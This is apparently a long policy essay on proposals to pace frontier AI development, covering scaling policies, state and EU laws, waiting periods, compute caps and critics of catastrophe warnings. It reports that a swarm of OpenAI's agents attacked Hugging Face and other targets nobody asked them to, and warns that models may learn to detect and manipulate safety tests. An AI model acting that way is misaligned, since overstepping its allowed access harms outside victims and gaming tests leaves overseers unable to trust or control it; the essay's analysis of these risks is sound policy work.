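Hubinger's plan depends on the difference between capability and safety evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a model could do if it tried, and he thought testers could already do this reliably with careful engineering. A safety evaluation measures what a model would try to do, and nobody knew how to do that reliably. Companies could therefore depend on capability tests while their models were too weak to take control from people. For stronger models, he wanted scaling policies to leave an explicit gap, which researchers would later fill with tests based on an understanding of a model's inner workings. A company that reached this level before the tests existed would have to stop until researchers had developed them.

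Meanwhile, governments would turn the companies' rules into law. Hubinger expected this to be easier once all but a reckless minority of the industry had accepted a standard.

If everyone followed this plan to the end, it might produce a pause as long as the one MIRI wants. The two sides differ over what developers may do before then. The pause letter put the burden of proof on developers, whereas a scaling policy lets them continue until a test finds danger, even if earlier tests missed it. Several people who commented on Hubinger's post raised this problem. One added that the right time to resume was when scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build advanced AI safely, which nobody could yet turn into a benchmark. If so, better drafting would not have fixed the vagueness Hubinger complained of, because it came from the state of the science.

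In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Simeon Campos, who had been working on AI standards in European and international bodies, compared the policies with the practice of older dangerous industries. Engineers in those industries first decide how much risk is acceptable, in both likelihood and severity. They then search systematically for everything that might go wrong, estimate each risk, and make changes until the remaining risk is within the limit. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years.

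Scaling policies start from a list of worrying abilities instead. Anthropic's first policy called it "unlikely" that a model at its third safety level could survive on its own in the outside world. Campos objected that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Without a number, nobody could tell after an accident whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. He also found no process for discovering dangers that weren't on the list. His own figures, which put the yearly chance of extinction from such a model as high as 5 per cent, were weak because they came from forecasters and researchers he knew. But he wanted an independent panel to produce better estimates with a published method, and the case for that does not depend on his figures.

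Campos was most critical of what he called the white knight clause, which lets a company go ahead with a dangerous system if it believes less careful rivals would otherwise get there first. He pointed out that no company thinks of itself as the bad one. Anthropic's first policy had only a weakened version of the clause. Its 2026 policy makes rivals' conduct central to its promises to delay, so the criticism applies more strongly now than when Campos made it.

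Two days after Campos, Holden Karnofsky, in *We're Not Ready* (2023), defended scaling policies as a compromise. Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if companies built sufficiently advanced AI soon, on something like their current course.

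Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would impose a global pause on making general AI more capable, building more chips for large training runs, and developing algorithms that would contribute to more capable AI. They would then lift the pause one safe step at a time, perhaps over decades. He supported scaling policies because most people did not share his views. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can still agree to stop if testing reveals it, since they would lose little by agreeing if they turn out to be right.

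He also feared that campaigners for a pause might win only a partial one. If governments banned large training runs but did not restrict chips or algorithms, developers could advance extremely fast once the ban ended. If enforcement were loose, the people most concerned about safety might stop developing AI and leave it to the least concerned. Karnofsky still thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress, set at the level of the best existing models, would probably be good even without international enforcement. But he thought one imposed by executive order would be bad if enforcement were patchy and the next administration was likely to cancel it.

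Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) likewise argued that the policies made a pause more likely but could not replace regulation. Hubinger, Karnofsky and Christiano all wanted the rules to be legally binding, which limits how far a company can cite them to defend voluntary promises. A commenter who returned to Hubinger's post in 2025 concluded that voluntary scaling policies were not "pauses done right", but policies imposed by regulation might be.

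### What the law now requires

Governments have since written parts of these frameworks into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

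SB 53 gives no official the power to block a model, but it requires a company to follow its published framework. The state can therefore enforce a promise to stop, but only if the company has written it into the framework. The company can later change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Its terms are close to California's, but its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final agreement between the governor and the legislature dropped that rule, which would have given the state its clearest ground for stopping a release.

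The European Union can go further. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the provider to assess and reduce that risk. Companies can follow a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to define in advance the level of risk they will accept, and not to proceed with a model that exceeds it. This meets part of Campos's complaint, although the companies still choose the level.

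The Act binds providers whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Of the three sets of rules, only Europe's let a regulator take a model off the market. Even then, the company could keep training and using the model in California.

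The frameworks and the laws now overlap, much as Hubinger hoped. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its internal practices, some of which go beyond what the law requires.

### A regulator that could block a release

Amodei now considers disclosure laws too weak. He wants the United States to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Anthropic's proposal would require a qualified outside tester to examine every model above some threshold of training compute. The tester would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

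If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Officials could use this power only for the four named risks, and the law would have to protect companies from arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects might do the testing. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report incidents promptly.

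This would make the government responsible for the fifth step of a safety framework. OpenAI would no longer make the final decision on whether its safeguards were adequate for a model like Astra, and a company that delayed a release would know that its American rivals faced the same test. The civil society coalition wants similar checks but would keep frontier models off the market until those checks existed, while Amodei would let companies continue in the meantime.

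However, the blocking power would apply only to deployment, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The security rules in Anthropic's proposal might make such an accident less likely, but no official would decide whether a company could train a more dangerous model.

The comparison with aircraft also depends on testers knowing what a safe design looks like. Testers can measure a model's skill at cyberattacks fairly directly. They have much less evidence about whether it would try to escape control, which Hubinger said nobody could test reliably in 2023. Anthropic's 2026 policy still warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Amodei's regulator could therefore assess two of the four risks, cyberattacks and biological weapons, more reliably than loss of control, the risk that most worries supporters of a halt.

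Amodei accepts that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He does not say what those measures would be or what evidence should trigger them.

### Red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for limits that no company could set aside by adding safeguards. More than 200 scientists and public figures launched it in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, what people must never do with it, and how to enforce those limits. The organisers' examples of what to forbid include mass surveillance, letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and systems that copy themselves without human permission or that people cannot shut down.

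This proposal lies between risk mitigation and prohibition. Some safety frameworks let a company justify crossing a red line by pointing to benefits or to a rival, but this proposal would not. It would still let a company build a model of any size that stayed within the limits, which Scher and colleagues would not allow.

Bans on particular uses resemble existing arms agreements and do not restrict the underlying model. Bans on a system's behaviour, such as copying itself, are harder to write. If governments forbid only the act, they learn of a violation after the system has copied itself. They could instead forbid building any system capable of copying itself, but then no safeguard would make such a system legal, and the ban could stop frontier training well short of superintelligence. An AI agent that can break into other companies' computers may already have most of the skills it needs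 to copy itself onto them.

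## The case for slowing down without stopping

In 2026 many people inside the industry began to ask for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Pacing is stricter than a safety framework, which lets a company work as fast as it can until a test finds a danger, but less strict than a moratorium, which stops all work on frontier models.

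The idea predates its name. In March 2026, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) argued that safe development depends partly on "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back AI when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. In his June essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ponderous tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and mainly wanted governments to act faster. By September he also wanted AI companies to slow down.

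Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing a speed. Developers would go faster when security is good and slower when acceleration would overwhelm institutions. He prefers this to a pause because a country that halts may later have to resume from a worse position. But he complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. A temporary stop would fit that definition, although most industry supporters of pacing do not want one.

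### What the July statement requests

Employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, which later rose to 1,171. They warn that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace people's ability to understand or control them. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

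The signatories request tools for slowing AI development, but as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, nobody would have to pause or slow anything now. The signatories explain that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone together. They leave open what should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last and who should enforce it.

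Like the extinction statement of 2023, this statement was easy to sign. Someone who thought the current speed was fine could still want a way to slow down later. Leo Gao of OpenAI went much further in a personal comment, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

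Even so, the industry's position had changed a lot since March 2023, when the most powerful people at the AI companies did not sign the pause letter. Amodei signed this statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

### Amodei's September essay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September over fears that the industry was moving so fast it could build models nobody could control. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, quotes Coxon's warning that in the most aggressive scenarios "by the end of next year things could be out of control already".

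Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets nobody had asked them to attack.

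That incident did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This was his own judgement, and it depended on capabilities continuing to accelerate. He had firmer evidence that the problem extended beyond OpenAI, since similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

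Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. These outsiders check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
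3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei denied that pacing meant "halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, outside evaluators would confirm this, and progress would still seem fast. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, though he thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023.

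Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Rivals have more reason to believe a company has slowed if outsiders with inside access confirm it, but evaluators do not themselves slow the company down. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, although bank supervisors answer to a public authority and Anthropic's evaluators work by agreement with the company. Anthropic's record on outside testing was also mixed. White notes that it had recently decided not to submit its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the UK's AI Security Institute.

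The heads of rival companies responded within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea of embedded evaluators great and promised "we will do the same". Elon Musk of xAI supported the proposal. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but said parts of the plan would need reassessment. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the most sceptical of the four, supported independent evaluators but also wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster, and warned that a handful of entities must not control the process. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American companies' warnings as fearmongering.

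White reports a firm commitment from only one of these four executives, Altman, and it concerned evaluators. Their support is therefore good evidence that they agree on outside scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that any of them would accept a particular speed. OpenAI had held back some of its training in August, but it did so to deal with a specific danger and without any agreement with its rivals.

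### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what a US law on frontier AI might contain. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, answered the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which quotes much of the detail. The outline has five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
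2. Outside testers examine frontier models, much as Amodei proposed in June.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who judge independently whether its safety practices are adequate and work as described.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The government slows development by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds, unless safety and security have improved to match.

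The June proposal covered only releases. The November outline would also let officials block training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This closes the gap the Hugging Face attack exposed. Lifland supports the power but expects officials to face disputed judgement calls, because no one knows much about assessing such risks.

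Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points, but he thinks the safety practices that Anthropic offers as a model for others are "woefully inadequate".

### How a waiting period works

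The speed limit in the fourth principle is a waiting period during which a new, more capable model may not be used to improve later models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially.

Amodei chose a waiting period because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. For years, AI companies have used models to write code that filters data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other extreme, AI might run the whole cycle of improvement without human involvement. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may soon be able to, and that any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously. He describes the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", comparing it to the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

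Suppose a company finishes a better model on 1 March. With a 60-day wait, its researchers could not use the model to develop the next one until the end of April. During those weeks, they could study and test the new model and repair its safeguards, while continuing their capability research with the previous model.

A waiting period set in days is the kind of measurable limit that campaigners against recursive self-improvement have struggled to find. An embedded evaluator could check it by comparing the date training ended with the company's records of how staff used the model. Deciding which models to cover is harder. Amodei's rule applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its model in many small steps might argue that no single step triggered the wait.

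Anthropic is trying a much shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models' capabilities.

The company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said publicly that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. More than 100 technical staff moved to safety and security work, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

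In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that measure, Anthropic gave up a good part of its possible lead, though this doesn't show how much the delay slows AI itself.

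### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI progress might speed up as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland used it to estimate how long each of Amodei's measures would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

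| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The delays grow at later milestones because they accumulate. Slower research makes the next model late, and researchers then have to wait before they can use that model too.

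The six-week pretraining delay gains much less time. Lifland's median estimate is that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic postponed one large training run while the rest of its research continued, so it can apply much of what its staff learn in the meantime to the run when it starts. The delay can still reduce a serious risk without postponing any milestone if Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft.

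All these figures depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. For the longer waiting period, Lifland assumed the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model. He calls this generous, and a rule limited to significantly better models would probably gain less time. The 14-day estimates depend on Anthropic keeping to the wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration, but it has so far promised only an experiment. Lifland warns that his estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain, since each is the middle of a wide range of results.

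Gould and Bostock's results do not independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the same model. That model has to assume how much automation will speed up research, and nobody has yet observed the later stages of that process. The Project also campaigns for stronger measures, so small numbers help its case. Lifland still finds even a 14-day waiting period worthwhile, partly because it lets a company practise the technique, but he wants a wait longer than 90 days.

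The estimates are most useful for comparison with Amodei's own goal. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals would not provide that much time. By their figures, a 60-day wait adds about a third of a year. The agency in his plan could close some of the gap by lengthening the wait. His fifth principle might also cause longer delays, but nobody can say how long without knowing where the thresholds would be and how quickly companies could meet them.

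### Limits on research compute or evidence of safety

Under Amodei's fifth principle, a company would slow down only when its safeguards had fallen behind its models. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, calls this approach safety-case-based pacing. A safety case is a company's argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company has to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

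Other members of the AI Futures Project would limit the resources for research regardless of the safety evidence. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of its computing that a company may use to make AI more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check.

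In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capability research, 19 per cent on serving customers and 4 per cent on other research, including safety. Under a 15 per cent cap, it would have to cut capability research to less than a quarter of that level, but it could use the freed chips for customers or safety work. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the period of runaway AI progress by a year. That is a far longer delay than the waiting periods would produce, but they think it is probably still too short to prevent AI from taking control. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted.

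A rule tied to safety evidence would not delay a company that could show its models were safe, whereas a fixed cap slows careful and reckless developers alike. Evan Hubinger, who defended scaling policies in 2023, still prefers to block a company's internal use of risky models, mostly within a system based on risk assessment.

Westover mainly objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy commercial pressure to approve models. He expects companies would carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Scher and colleagues say much the same about inspectors. Amodei's plan can't easily avoid this problem either, because someone would have to decide whether safety has kept up.

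Westover also thinks such a system would act too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than the driver expects. Thieves might steal a company's methods long before it built a model too dangerous to use. Rivals also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now visibly gives something up. He would begin with a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a strict limit on research compute.

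Enforcing a cap also takes judgement. Larsen and Dean count any computing that makes AI more capable toward the cap, even if its main purpose is safety, and they admit that they have no crisp definition and many borderline cases. A company could try to pass off capability research as safety research. Still, it is easier for an auditor to judge what a computing job was for than whether a new kind of mind will obey its makers, and a single mistake about a job matters much less.

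Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tested where the compute for extra safety research should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from customers early on, while leaving capability research at full speed, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent when the starting risk was lower. Also cutting capability research lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point, even under the best rule. This suggests that a company could reduce the risk considerably without slowing down, although a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe would hardly justify continuing. The model also cannot be used to estimate what a slowdown of many years would achieve, because its regulator has to meet a deadline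 for every advance in capability.

The two approaches can also work together. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that governments set thresholds for automated research that is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as new applications of AI. Governments would thus use evidence to decide when to act, and the shift in resources would slow the research.

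Lifland and Dean compared compute caps with waiting periods in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). They found that caps were similar or slightly better. Ideally they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting effects. If one proved much easier to pass into law, they would push for that one.

### Why pause advocates want more

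People who want a halt object that all these measures leave companies moving in the wrong direction. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50, then changed the figure to 85 after the November essay. In either case, he advises stopping the car.

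Häggström also calculates how much time the 14-day wait would add. If six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the world from a point of no return, and nobody makes any progress during the waits, the policy would delay that point by 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate is lower, at 37 days, because they assume research continues during the wait. Häggström's deeper, moral objection is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay that.

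Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to align a superintelligence with high confidence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a purely domestic slowdown cannot make the risk very small.

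Amodei had rejected a halt in the November essay itself, where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland's plan partly addresses the worry about authoritarian states, since it allows the United States to resume development if China refuses a deal. It does not address Amodei's view that good choices and a little more time can make the risk very small. On that view, a long halt would give up years of medical progress to solve a problem that careful companies could solve while developing AI. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

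## Critics who reject both calls

Two groups of critics objected to both the pause letter and the extinction statement. One believes that talk of a future catastrophe diverts attention from the harm companies are already doing. The other, sceptical about catastrophe, thinks that people exaggerate the danger or that restraint would itself do harm. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, records both views. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" than about evil AI. Another objected that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all".

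### Present harms and the companies responsible

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Four of the paper's authors, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), criticized the letter within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

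They named three harms that they said the letter ignored: companies exploit workers and take other people's data to make products that enrich a few firms, synthetic media reproduce oppression and make information less reliable, and a small number of people gain power at everyone else's expense. The pause would have done little about these harms because it would have left existing products on sale, but the letter also called for developers to be liable for harm.

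Gebru and her co-authors also objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", because people who think of a chatbot as a mind may trust its answers too readily and may hold the machine responsible for its maker's choices. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold companies responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including artists, gig workers and workers traumatised by filtering AI output. In their view, companies build ever larger models because it is profitable, and regulation can change that.

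Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, put the point more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Two months later, Chirag Shah of the University of Washington raised the same objection to the extinction statement. In TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement*, he compared too much concern about extinction to building fallout shelters while people go hungry.

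In 2024, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, also complained about diverted attention, but it blamed companies' access to lawmakers rather than fear of extinction. US senators had held nine "insight forums" on AI and then published a list of proposals. Kak and Myers West, the institute's co-executive directors, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that moved the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry.

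Some critics of the industry had come to accept much of the warning about AI's dangers by September 2026. When AI executives called for slower development that month, the digital rights group Fight for the Future responded with *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The group's director, Evan Greer, said nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires" but that people should believe them about the danger. Greer wanted strict regulation to address the harm companies had already done and prevent more, without undermining open source models or entrenching the largest firms. The statement does not ask for a moratorium.

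Many other rights groups went further. The civil society coalition demanded its global moratorium two weeks later, although objections to the 2023 letter had come largely from people with the same concerns about labour, surveillance and discrimination. The movement's demands have changed, but this doesn't show that the individual critics of 2023 have changed their minds.

### Do extinction warnings distract people?

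The diversion claim is partly about psychology, so it can be tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms, and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much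 they would matter.

If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms, those who read the warnings should rate these harms lower than the control group does. The table shows how much their ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | First result | Result in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
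| Likelihood within ten years (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42, the only result that fits the diversion claim, narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The warnings did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in the third experiment thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

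These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers forget about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about legislators and funders, because a participant can rate every risk highly, while a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. Years of news coverage and lobbying may also have effects that five headlines do not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation unresolved.

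The evidence about institutions is thinner. AlgorithmWatch, a rights group that studies automated decisions, argues in a position paper that treating superintelligence as inevitable pushes aside democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability. It notes that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That figure doesn't show where the money would have gone otherwise. A donor who fears extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics rather than on studying biased algorithms.

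It is also hard to tell whether extinction warnings feed hype and investment, as some critics claim, or result from them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people more worried. The paper takes one version of the diversion argument more seriously. Executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from current harms, though they could do this without mentioning extinction.

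Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and found that such warnings had not led to sustained public action, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern. Campaigners who fear a catastrophe therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

Experts also do not divide neatly between present and future risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24, the three kinds of harm that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 per cent chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Concentrated power, disinformation and dangerous capabilities each drew between 21 and 24 per cent.

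The division between present and future harm has also become less clear since 2023. Mitchell was working at Hugging Face when she criticised the pause letter, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked that company. People who fear losing control of AI see the attack as a small example of what worries them. It was also a present harm, and both the victim and the company responsible are known. Rules that held OpenAI accountable for it would satisfy much of what Gebru and her co-authors asked for and give every developer a reason to contain its agents.

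Critics who want to put present harms first also need to show that the future danger is small enough to set aside. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Critics cannot meet that test by pointing to the certainty of present harms. They would have to argue that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which is closer to what the second set of critics believes.

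### The case that the danger is overstated

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. The incidents of 2026 did not change his mind. In an interview with Forlini (2026), published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called the incidents "totally preventable". He said OpenAI's agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software.

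LeCun opposed a slowdown in Seoul on 12 October and gave more of his reasoning. Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, a Korean news report, quotes him as saying that current AI understands too little of the physical world and mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. He also said that developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. He sees no chance that a superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over, because AI improves gradually in many fields. He said that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards.

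Software is a large exception. An AI agent needs skill with software, but little understanding of the physical world, to break into a company's computers or help build its own successor. Progress also extends beyond LeCun's two exceptions. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. It also quotes an insider admitting that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

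LeCun's account of the Hugging Face attack is also disputed. Dario Amodei wrote that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. Even if LeCun is right that a better sandbox would have contained the agents, a leading AI company failed to build one. LeCun also thinks many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which is a reason to doubt that they will contain more capable agents unless someone requires them to.

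LeCun's comparison with jets also supports outside supervision. Jets are safe partly because regulators must approve a design before passengers fly in it, and Amodei has proposed a similar requirement for frontier models. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger against a halt than against mandatory testing and security.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, has been equally consistent. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that in September 2026 he repeated what he had told a US Senate forum in 2023 and added that the warnings were a publicity wave meant to shape regulation. Calling a danger science fiction is a judgement about how likely it is, and recent events have made that judgement harder to defend. For example, a swarm of AI agents broke out of a test to hack other companies, which would also have sounded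 like science fiction in 2023.

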